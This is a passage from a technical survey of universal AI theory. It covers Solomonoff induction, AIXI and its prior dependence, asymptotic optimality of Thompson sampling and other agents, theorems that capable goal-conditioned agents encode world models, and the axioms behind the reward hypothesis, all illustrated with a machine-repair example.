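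Suppose an owner's eight attempts at repair have gone 01010101, where 0 is a failure and 1 a success. Program A is 20 bits long and prints 01 forever. Program B is 32 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. Both fit the data, but A has 2¹² = 4,096 times the weight of B because it is 12 bits shorter. If these were the only two programs, the owner would expect the ninth attempt to fail with probability 0.9998. If it succeeded, that would rule out A and leave B with all the weight.

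Program C has 10 bits and copies whatever follows it on the input tape, which amounts to the hypothesis that the results are coin tosses. C needs eight more bits to print the results of eight attempts, or 18 in all, so at that point it has four times the weight of A. If the pattern continues, each further attempt adds one bit to C's total and none to A's. The two then have equal weight after ten attempts, and after 20 attempts A has 1,024 times the weight of C.

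This prior works very well for prediction. If a program generates an endless sequence x of 0s and 1s, a predictor based on M makes at most a fixed multiple of K(x) mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that switching to another universal machine changes the number of mistakes only by a constant.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts, and introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The programs now read the agent's actions a and print percepts e, each made up of an observation and a reward r. At step t, AIXI takes the action

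aₜ = arg max over aₜ Σ over eₜ … max over aₘ Σ over eₘ { (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ over p 2^(−|p|) }

where m is the last step of the agent's life and the innermost sum runs over the programs p that print e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost sum is the total weight of the programs that reproduce everything so far and then print one possible future, and it multiplies the total reward in that future. Programs that get the past wrong are left out of the sum, which is the only Bayesian updating AIXI needs. Dividing the sum by the total weight of all programs that fit the past would turn it into a posterior probability, but would not change which action is best. The sums over e average over what the environment might do, and the maxima over a pick the best reply to each possibility. This is the same backward calculation that the owner of the broken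 machine used with a finite horizon.

An equivalent form also allows discounting. Each environment ν in the class gets a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), and the weighted average of the environments' predictions is a single mixture environment, ξ. AIXI is the optimal policy in ξ, which makes it Bayes-optimal by definition. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls it a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. AIXI doesn't need states, resets or a finite environment, but practical programs can only approximate it because it needs unlimited computation. It is also not part of the world that its programs simulate.

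The heir to the broken machine attempts a repair only if the probability that repairs work is above about 0.13. Suppose only two programs still fit the data, one in which repairs always work and one in which they never do. If the second is two bits shorter, the first has probability 1/5 and the heir tries a repair. If the second is three bits shorter, the first has probability 1/9 and the heir never tries one. The prior depends on program lengths, which depend on the universal machine, so the choice of universal machine can determine whether the heir ever learns that repairs work.

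### Bad universal machines

Leike and Hutter prove that this dependence can be arbitrarily bad. They scale values to lie between 0 and 1 and, for any computable policy π, however poor, construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as the mixture ξ predicts while the agent follows π. Once the agent deviates from π, ν gives zero reward forever. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, for some small ε.

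While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. Departing from π has a value of at most ε/(1 + ε), because the agent would then get no reward in ν and at most 1 in ξ. If the value of following π under ξ is greater than ε, AIXI follows π. With ε = 0.01, it follows any policy from which it expects more than 1% of the highest possible reward, and it does so forever if that expectation stays above 1%. Leike and Hutter call this prior the dogmatic prior.

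Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π would average 1/3 per step, although random guessing would average 1/2. An agent that cared only about its next reward would not be stuck following π, because the punishment the prior predicts for deviating affects only later rewards.

The dogmatic prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight. Requiring that its universal machine can imitate an ordinary one with a short program doesn't exclude it either, because for ε = 0.01 the imitation takes only 7 extra bits. For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before running a program. All actions look equally good to an AIXI based on this machine, so every policy is optimal.

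One response is to measure AIXI by a standard other than its own prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it does not. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not match or beat π in every environment.

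Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average value over computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. The score depends on which universal Turing machine defines the prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it is built on the same machine as the measure, but it can score close to the minimum if it is built on another. Any computable policy scores close to the maximum under some choice of machine for the measure.

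The machines in these proofs are contrived. A more natural choice might avoid the problem, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable weighting exists. Bayes-optimal agents do much better in some smaller classes, such as MDPs where the agent keeps returning to every state. There, their value converges to the optimum if their horizon grows without limit. In the class of all computable environments, an agent that discounts the future starts exploiting too early to correct a bad prior.

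### Optimality in the limit

A standard that does not depend on the prior is asymptotic optimality. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every environment in the class,

V∗(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

where hₜ is the history at step t and both values count rewards from that point on. In the strong version, the gap goes to zero with probability 1. In the version "in mean", the expected gap goes to zero. In the weak version, the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1. For example, a policy that makes a deliberate mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly but not strongly optimal, because the mistakes become rare but never stop.

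Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this by proving that no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior is. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) shows that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in this class, and that for reasonable discount functions no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal. A deterministic agent has to keep setting aside periods for exploration, and it behaves suboptimally during each one. A random agent can avoid this by exploring with probability 1/t at step t. It then explores infinitely often, but the probability that it explores at any given step goes to zero.

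Thompson sampling adds randomness to a Bayesian learner. The agent draws one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. This horizon is long enough to include nearly all of the discounted reward, for example 44 steps if γ = 0.9 and the agent ignores the last 1%. A Bayes-optimal heir who gives repairs a 5% chance of working never attempts one, but a Thompson sampler with the same beliefs draws an environment in which repairs work once in 20 draws on average, attempts a repair, and learns whether repairs work.

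*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean if the class of environments is countable and contains the true environment, and the prior gives the true environment positive probability. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes and its discounting meets some mild conditions, its regret is sublinear.

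They also show that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 per step, and a two-step detour leads to a higher reward only after an unknown date, which may never come. If it never comes, the agent still samples the hypothesis that the date has passed infinitely often. Each time, it completes the detour, although turning back halfway would be better, and the gap to the optimal value is then at least 0.045 for γ = 0.9. They leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) credits them with a proof that it is, but their paper does not contain one.

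Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward while it learns. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.999, and exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent sticks with the first lever. The Thompson sampler tries about 500 levers that give nothing before it finds the best one, and then needs about 500,000 more steps to make up the lost reward.

Cohen and colleagues built the first agent known to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Their agent, Inq, usually takes the Bayes-optimal action but sometimes follows an "expedition", a plan for the next m steps chosen to change its posterior as much as possible in expectation. Inq takes a step of an expedition with probability proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). Because its prior has finite entropy, Inq can gain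 only a finite amount of information, and exploration dies out as Inq gains it. By then Inq can predict the results of any course of action, including those it does not take. The proof requires a bounded horizon, which a constant γ ensures.

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) shows that optimism leads to asymptotic optimality in finite or compact classes of environments. Optimism is also the principle behind the algorithms with regret bounds.

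These theorems give no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes. Like γ-regret, the standard does not count what an agent loses when exploration leads it into a trap.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI searches through every possible future before each action. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced this search with learning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture ζ over policies as well as a mixture ξ over environments. It uses ζ to predict its own future actions, estimates the value of each possible next action on that basis, and takes the best one:

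aₜ = arg max over a of Q(hₜ, a)

where Q is the value in ξ of taking action a and then behaving as ζ predicts. Each choice is at least as good as the predicted behaviour, and ζ learns to expect the improved choices. This is much like policy iteration.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value in ξ and AIXI's goes to zero. Like AIXI's optimality, this result is relative to the prior. The proof assumes that the true environment is in the environment class, that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the policy class, and that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this last condition means that the shortfall from optimal value the agent expects after the worst next action must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall it expects after its usual action, or about 1.11 times for γ = 0.9.

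Catt and colleagues did not construct any policy class that contains the agent, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. This is difficult because the agent's policy depends on its predictions about that same policy. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a class with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle answers at random when a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. Wyeth and colleagues do not address the off-policy condition, which nobody had shown to hold for any pair of classes.

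Kim and Lee (*A Model-Free Universal AI*, 2026) remove the need for that condition by making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability. The agent then keeps gathering evidence about actions it would not otherwise choose. They prove that, with probability 1, its value in the true environment eventually comes within ε of the optimum and stays there, where ε depends on the exploration rate. AIXI cannot match this for ε below 1/4 because it is deterministic. The two classes must still contain the true environment and the agent's own policy.

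Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, the first model-free agent with such a guarantee in general environments. AIQI predicts only the return, which is how much reward will follow each action over the next H steps, whereas AIXI predicts observations. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. Its prior is over ways of predicting its own returns from the history, rather than over environments. Because a return becomes known only H steps later, AIQI runs N predictors in rotation, with N larger than H. Each predictor handles every Nth step, so it has the results of its earlier predictions before it makes the next.

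For any ε > 0, suitable settings bring AIQI within ε of the optimal value in the same strong sense. For example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to take a random action once in 1,000 steps, predict returns over 66 steps on a scale of 1,000 levels, and rotate 104 predictors. The main assumption, again a form of realizability, is that the class of predictors contains the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. That policy depends on the predictors, so the known way to satisfy the assumption also uses a reflective oracle.

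AIQI learns the value of its actions only under the behaviour that produced its data. If it learns from the records of an owner who switched a machine off after every repair, it will conclude that repairs bring no reward. If the records also show that working machines earn money, AIXI can use them to plan to repair the machine and keep it running. In general, if some policy can learn to act optimally in every environment of a class from another agent's records, AIXI can too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks this property.

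## Whether a capable agent must have a model of its world

Some of the agents described so far, such as UCB-VI and AIXI, plan with a model of their environment. Others, such as Q-learning and AIQI, learn only how much reward their actions bring. A general theory of agents has to settle whether a model is optional or whether every sufficiently capable agent has one in some form.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the first view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He proposed that the world is its own best model, that an agent can consult it by continually sensing and acting, and that all intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit internal representations. Richens, Abel and colleagues write in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the success of model-free agents on a wide range of tasks has largely confirmed his view, but they also see mounting evidence that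 such agents learn implicit models.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had defended the opposite view in 1970 with the good regulator theorem. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. As Richens and colleagues explain, the theorem shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its system, making it as predictable as possible, must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state, but it may assign the same action to every state. For example, if switching a machine off makes it perfectly predictable, the best regulator always switches it off and needs to know nothing about the machine.

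Representation theorems in decision theory don't show that an agent has learned anything about its environment. Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility under some set of beliefs, but those beliefs may be false.

### Agents that accept many goals

Richens and colleagues set a stricter test by asking whether an observer could compute the environment's true transition probabilities, within a stated error, from the agent's policy alone.

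The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. It is also communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state, and its policy is goal-conditioned, which means it gives an action for every combination of history and goal.

The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of target states, or to take a given action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these in a fixed order, and its depth n is the length of the list. An agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequential goals. In Richens and colleagues' example, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

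The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. This condition is a form of regret bound. The theorem assumes that the policy is deterministic, but it assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained, or whether its preferences are consistent.

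### A bet on the first move

Let P be the probability of some transition. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy determines an estimate P̂ of it with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for every transition in the environment and any n above 1.

The proof makes the agent bet. Suppose each attempt to repair a broken machine succeeds with probability P, and a working machine breaks down from time to time, so that there is always another chance to repair it. The goal has two alternatives:

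- start with the action "repair", and then have at most k successes in 25 attempts at repair;
- start with the action "run", and then have more than k successes in 25 attempts.

The first action commits the agent to one alternative. After that, the agent can always return to a broken machine, because the environment is communicating and the goal has no deadline. The best achievable chance of success under either alternative therefore depends only on P, through the binomial distribution. The observer presents the goal for k = 0, 1, 2, ... and records when the agent first bets on "at most k". An optimal agent changes its bet near the median number of successes, about 25P, so the switching point divided by 25 estimates P.

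If P = 0.5, the probability of at most 11 successes is 0.35, of at most 12 it is 0.5, and of at most 13 it is 0.65. An agent with δ = 0.1 must take the better bet at 11 and at 13, so it must switch at 12 or 13. The estimate is then 0.48 or 0.52, which is off by 0.02.

The theorem guarantees less than this, because its bound has to hold for all values of P and δ. Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for the attempt and one for its outcome, and the opening action adds one, so 25 attempts correspond to a depth of n = 51. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 at n = 51 and 0.0105 at n = 5001, so making the goals about a hundred times deeper makes the bound ten times smaller. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

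Even a mostly unsuccessful agent can encode an accurate model. If δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but the bound on the model's error at n = 5001 is still 0.032. For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability being estimated. If P = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the bound at n = 51 is 0.0067, more than six times P, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

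A Q-learning agent with a single reward function is not a counterexample, because it has learned to pursue only one goal. If someone trained a separate table of action values for each bet, they could work out the transition probabilities from the tables together, although no table lists where an action leads. In this sense, Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to a general agent. They add that generalising to long tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the environment.

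### Short horizons and a first experiment

The bound gives no information at n = 1, where its denominator is zero. To find out whether this is only a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues study myopic agents, which must achieve their goals immediately after their first action. They prove that even an optimal myopic policy does not bound any single transition probability. For example, an agent that wants a broken machine to work at the next step only has to know that repairing it is more likely to help than running it, so it will choose repair whether repairs succeed 1% of the time or always.

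They also tested a simplified version of the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The method saw only the agents' answers to bets. These are some of the mean errors in the recovered probabilities:

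| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing goal depth beyond 50 helped little, presumably because the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's worst-case condition did not hold. The recovery still worked, and its average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agents kept their average failure rate to 0.04.

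These agents were model-based. Each estimated transition probabilities from its walk and used them to choose its bets. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent known to have one, even when the agent is unreliable. It does not test the more surprising part of the theorem, which concerns agents that nobody designed to have a model.

Richens and colleagues suggest using this in AI safety, where several proposals need a predictive model of an agent and its surroundings to check whether the agent's plans are safe. The theorem guarantees that the model recovered from an agent improves as the agent becomes more capable. However, the method must query the agent separately about each transition, and they leave a scalable version for future work.

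### Random policies and fewer goals

In February 2026, Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the assumption of a deterministic policy. An agent that may randomise can hedge its bets, and if it tosses a fair coin each time it gets at least half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing. The result therefore requires δ < 1/2. The observer now looks for the point at which the agent begins to favour the other alternative. With N attempts, the error is at most

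√( 2P(1 − P)L/N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.189 for 25 attempts and 0.0134 for 2,500, compared with 0.105 and 0.0105 for a deterministic agent. Randomising weakens the guarantee, but the error still goes to zero as the goals get deeper.

Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds when the agent sees only observations and the goals still refer to the true states. This is surprising because it includes environments in which all states look alike and the agent never knows where it is. The bound still holds there because the goals have no deadline. After placing its bet, an agent that acts at random will eventually make all the required attempts, and no policy can do better, so the agent only has to know which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking time.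 The result does fail if the goals refer to observations, because an optimal agent would then need to know nothing about the transitions in an environment where everything looks the same.

Cifuentes's third result needs far fewer goals. The original theorem assumes competence at every composite goal up to a given depth, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Its proof uses only a small selection of them, but each combines an enormous number of alternatives, one for every order in which successes and failures could occur. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. Richens and colleagues also used two-alternative goals in their experiment.

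Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 each time it runs, and an agent can bet either that it breaks down on the next run or that it survives the next s runs. The probability of surviving is 0.109 for s = 21 and 0.098 for s = 22, so an optimal agent bets on survival at s = 21 and on breakdown at s = 22. From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the breakdown probability lies between 0.099 and 0.103. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes proves an error of order log n/n with such goals, again for δ < 1/2, although he thinks this restriction only simplifies the proof.

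### Average performance and hidden states

The assumption that an agent does well on every goal is hard to satisfy and harder to check. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces it with low average regret over a specified set of bets, and also allows random policies. When the agent observes the state, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about

1.73/√N + 1.5 δ̄

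for one choice of the constants, where N is the number of attempts and δ̄ is the average regret. With 2,500 attempts and an average regret of 0.01, this is 0.05.

Unlike the worst-case bound, this one does not go to zero as the goals get deeper while the regret stays the same. An agent can know nothing about a few transitions and still have a low average.

When states are hidden, Nayebi defines the bets by what the agent will observe. Each test consists of a series of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether the result will occur. He proves that an agent with low average regret rarely takes the wrong side when the odds are clearly uneven. But the odds cannot always be recovered from the bets. An agent that gives an event a probability of 0.6 places the same bet as one that gives it 0.9. Nayebi also constructs two environments with different probabilities in which the optimal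 bet on every test is the same.

He recovers the probabilities by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, which he sets at K different levels. The mean squared error is then at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average regret. With ten levels, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.15 for an agent with average regret 0.01. This result at least partly answers a question that Richens and colleagues left open about what an agent must learn when it cannot see the whole state.

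None of these bets reveals counterfactuals, which are facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that two repair methods each succeed half the time. In one environment, whenever one method fails, the other would have failed too, while in a second environment the other would have worked. The transition probabilities are the same in both environments, so every policy achieves every goal equally often in both. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of the transition probabilities does not, in general, determine the counterfactuals.

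### What the agent must remember

When states are hidden, the belief state is sufficient for optimal action, but this does not show that an agent needs anything like it. Nayebi proves a form of necessity. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way in both, so it will do badly in at least one.

Suppose the owner with the unreliable gauge runs the machine once more. The chance that the gauge will read "working" is 0.54 after one "broken" reading and 0.26 after two in a row. An owner who remembers only the latest reading does best to bet on "broken" in both cases, but after a single "broken" reading this bet wins about 14% less often than a bet on "working". The only distinctions the theorem requires the agent to keep are those that matter for the bets it faces. Its memory may otherwise look nothing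 like a belief state.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can see the state but does not know which of several environments, or domains, it is in. Suppose that two domains require different actions at the same state, and that every near-optimal policy passes through that state at a certain time with at least some fixed probability. Then the memory of any agent that does well enough in both domains must tend to differ between them at that state and time.

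They also give a minimum size for the difference. Suppose an agent is certain to reach a fork at step 10, γ is 0.99, and a wrong turn there reduces value by 0.5. If the agent comes within 0.1 of the optimal value in both domains, its memories in the two must differ enough that an observer who starts from even odds could use them to name the domain correctly at least 78% of the time.

Their test environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that ends in a fork. In one of its two domains, the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. The results, averaged over eight training runs, were as follows:

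- An agent without memory reached the right end 19% of the time, although always choosing the same direction would have given 50%.
- An agent that also saw its last few states and actions succeeded 88% of the time.
- Two agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, managed 75% and 78%.
- A memoryless agent that was told the domain always succeeded.

On the first visit to the fork, a simple classifier could not identify the domain from any agent's internal state. By later visits, its accuracy was 97% to 100% for the agents with memory and still 50% for the agent without memory.

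The experiment illustrates the idea behind the theorem better than it tests it. The best policy for a known domain reaches the fork once and never comes back, so the theorem can apply only to the first arrival. No agent has then seen anything that distinguishes the domains, and the theorem implies only that an agent not told the domain can't be near-optimal. Training difficulties also affected the scores. A recurrent agent told the domain succeeded only 78% of the time, so the other recurrent agents' failures can't all be due to missing information.

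Yamin and colleagues prove separately that an agent's memory can contain a model of the local transitions, provided that someone could use the memory to estimate the values of a rich set of additional goals. These goals measure one-step predictions, so the condition already assumes much of what the result concludes. In ForkWorld, a network trained to predict the next state at the fork from one recurrent agent's memory was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. For the agent without memory, the network did no better than this baseline.

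### Models that are accurate only in places

The bound of Richens and colleagues goes to zero as goals get deeper if the failure rate stays fixed below 1. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *World Models in Pieces* that this condition is hard to meet. An agent that achieves some goal 1% less often than the best policy falls more than 10% short of that policy if it has to achieve the goal 11 times in a row, returning to the start each time. After 69 repetitions it falls more than 50% short. The proof covers deterministic agents that act only on the current state and goal, and so make the same mistakes on every repetition. Unless such an agent is perfectly optimal, it exceeds any given failure rate below 1 once the goals are deep enough.

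Lu and colleagues respond by certifying one transition at a time. Their bets are between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in N attempts. If the agent has a failure rate below δ on these bets, with δ < 1/2, the error for that transition is at most

1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

The agent need not be competent anywhere else. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new bound is 0.055 for 25 attempts, about half the bound of Richens and colleagues at the same depth. For 2,500 attempts it is 0.031, about three times theirs, because its second term does not shrink with depth. The new bound is more useful for moderately deep goals and very reliable agents.

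Certification requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. The algorithm checks whether this value is consistent with the agent's bets and rejects the transition if it is not. The method is therefore suited to auditing what an agent knows when the auditor already has a simulator or good records. Rejecting inconsistent transitions also partly explains the lower error reported for certified ones.

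In a maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent, which also planned with an explicit model, reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when asked to write on the paper.

They also warn about reading models from behaviour without outside checks. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who assumes the agent is competent could mistake that model for the truth.

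### Does the agent use the model?

An agent does not necessarily use the model that an observer can recover from it. For example, an agent could store the switching point for every transition, use it to place the opening bet, and then act at random forever. By Cifuentes's argument, this agent does as well as possible on all the "at most k" and "more than k" goals. Its switching points are a table of transition probabilities in another notation, so the agent does contain a model, as the theorem states. But it never uses that table to find a route or compare two plans.

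Richens and colleagues accept this limit, stating that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning. Some interpretability researchers look for evidence of use by changing a network's internal state and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues object that an agent whose behaviour adapts consistently to such changes must already have a causal model, so the test risks being circular.

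Part of the disagreement with Brooks is therefore about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term now covers everything from learned simulators to policies that contain a model only implicitly. Brooks denied that agents need explicit representations, and an agent without any could still satisfy the theorem. The theorem rules out an agent that performs well on these goals but lacks the information.

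The theorem rules this out partly because the goals require the agent to place its bet with its first action, before it can try anything. Brooks's agent learns about the world by interacting with it, so it would have to bet before it could learn. If it could attempt a few hundred repairs first, it could start with no knowledge of repairs and still bet well. The theorem is about what a policy must contain when the agent has to succeed without practice. Richens and colleagues recognise the alternative, and expect that agents will need to keep learning as they act wherever an accurate model is out of reach.

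The goals are also close to direct questions about probabilities. Few ordinary tasks require an agent to know whether a repair will succeed more than 12 times in 25. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that many other sets would probably do. Cifuentes's runs of successes and failures are one such set, but they still test whether the agent knows how often a single transition occurs. Nayebi includes the dependence on goals in his conclusion, writing that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Nobody has yet proved a similar result for a natural collection of everyday tasks.

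The recovery theorems also require a communicating environment, because the observer learns a probability from bets on many repetitions of the same transition. If a repair might destroy the machine permanently, the agent can't be asked to survive 25 such accidents. A bet on a single attempt reveals only whether the probability is above or below one half. An agent would place that bet correctly even if it put the risk of destruction at 10% when it was really 0.1%, or the other way round.

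## Goals that a reward signal may not capture

The agents in the recovery theorems had to meet conditions, such as succeeding in more than 12 of 25 attempts at repair. In classical theory, the agent instead receives a numerical reward at every step and aims to maximise the expected total. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

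Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a reward of the usual kind can capture. They represent a goal as a ranking of lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories. The ranking does not depend on the environment, which only limits the lotteries that the agent can obtain. The agent prefers one policy to another if, for every large enough n, it prefers the first policy's lottery on n-step histories to the second's. The paper proves that a reward of the usual kind captures such a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

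### The five axioms

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

The completeness axiom requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with no view violates the axiom. Someone who thinks justice and mercy cannot be compared would reject the axiom and accept a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that the reward hypothesis excludes incomparable goals.

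Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A buyer who ignores small differences in price may violate it. The buyer may prefer each slightly better and slightly more expensive machine to the one before, yet prefer the cheapest machine to the most expensive. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can contain such a cycle.

Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. People who want to satisfy a constraint on average reject this. Suppose a permit allows a machine's owner to produce an expected 0.5 units of waste per day. Running the machine fast earns 10 and makes 1 unit of waste. Running it slowly earns 4 and leaving it idle earns nothing, and neither makes any waste. The owner prefers running it slowly to running it fast, because running it fast would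 exceed the limit. But if a coin toss decides whether the machine stays idle, running it fast the rest of the time meets the limit and earns 5 on average, while running it slowly earns 2, so the owner now prefers running it fast.

The continuity axiom requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. An owner who accepts no risk of injury for any amount of money has preferences that violate this axiom. Let A be an income of 10, B an income of 4, and C an injury. Any chance of C makes the mixture worse than B, and with no chance of C the mixture is A, which is better than B. Melvin Hausner dropped this axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several components in order of priority.

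A ranking satisfies these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on histories such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This gives a weak form of the reward hypothesis, since we can set the reward after each step to the change in u. But unlike a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, this reward may depend on the whole history, and a bounded agent may be unable to compute it.

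The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, goes beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern and makes the reward Markov. Let t be a single transition, meaning one observation and one action, and let t·A be the lottery in which t happens first and A follows. In terms of utilities, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · { u(A) − u(B) }

for some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that does not depend on A or B. Bowling and colleagues state it as a preference between coin tosses. If γ(t) = 1, the agent must be indifferent between a toss for "t then A" or B, and a toss for "t then B" or A. It faces t with probability one half in both cases, and it must not care which of the two lotteries t delays.

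The reward now follows in one step. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

which is the reward for the first step plus the discounted worth of the rest. A constant γ below 1 gives the discounted return, γ = 1 gives an undiscounted total, and a transition with γ(t) = 0 ends an episode.

Because γ(t) is never negative, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference about what comes later, but cannot reverse it. Someone who judges each step by how it fits with the others will reject the axiom and would want a reward that depends on the history.

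### A task with no Markov reward

A workshop alternates between a day shift and a night shift and runs one of its two machines in each. The owner wants both machines to get some rest, so a policy is acceptable if it runs one machine by day and the other by night. The state is the shift, which changes regardless of what the owner does.

Starting by day, a policy that runs machine i by day and machine j by night has the value

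V(i, j) = { r(day, i) + γ r(night, j) } / (1 − γ²).

Adding these values in pairs shows that

V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2),

because both sides contain the same four rewards. If the two acceptable policies are both optimal, the two unacceptable ones have the same average value as they do. Neither can be above the optimum, so both must equal it, and all four policies are optimal. Nor can any reward rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, since the sums would then differ.

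The workshop task is a version of an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which also gives the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of four directions will do. The workshop task violates the fifth axiom because the owner prefers machine 2 at night if machine 1 ran by day, and machine 1 if machine 2 did. A reward can capture the goal if the state also records which machine ran last, because the reward can then be higher when the owner switches machines.

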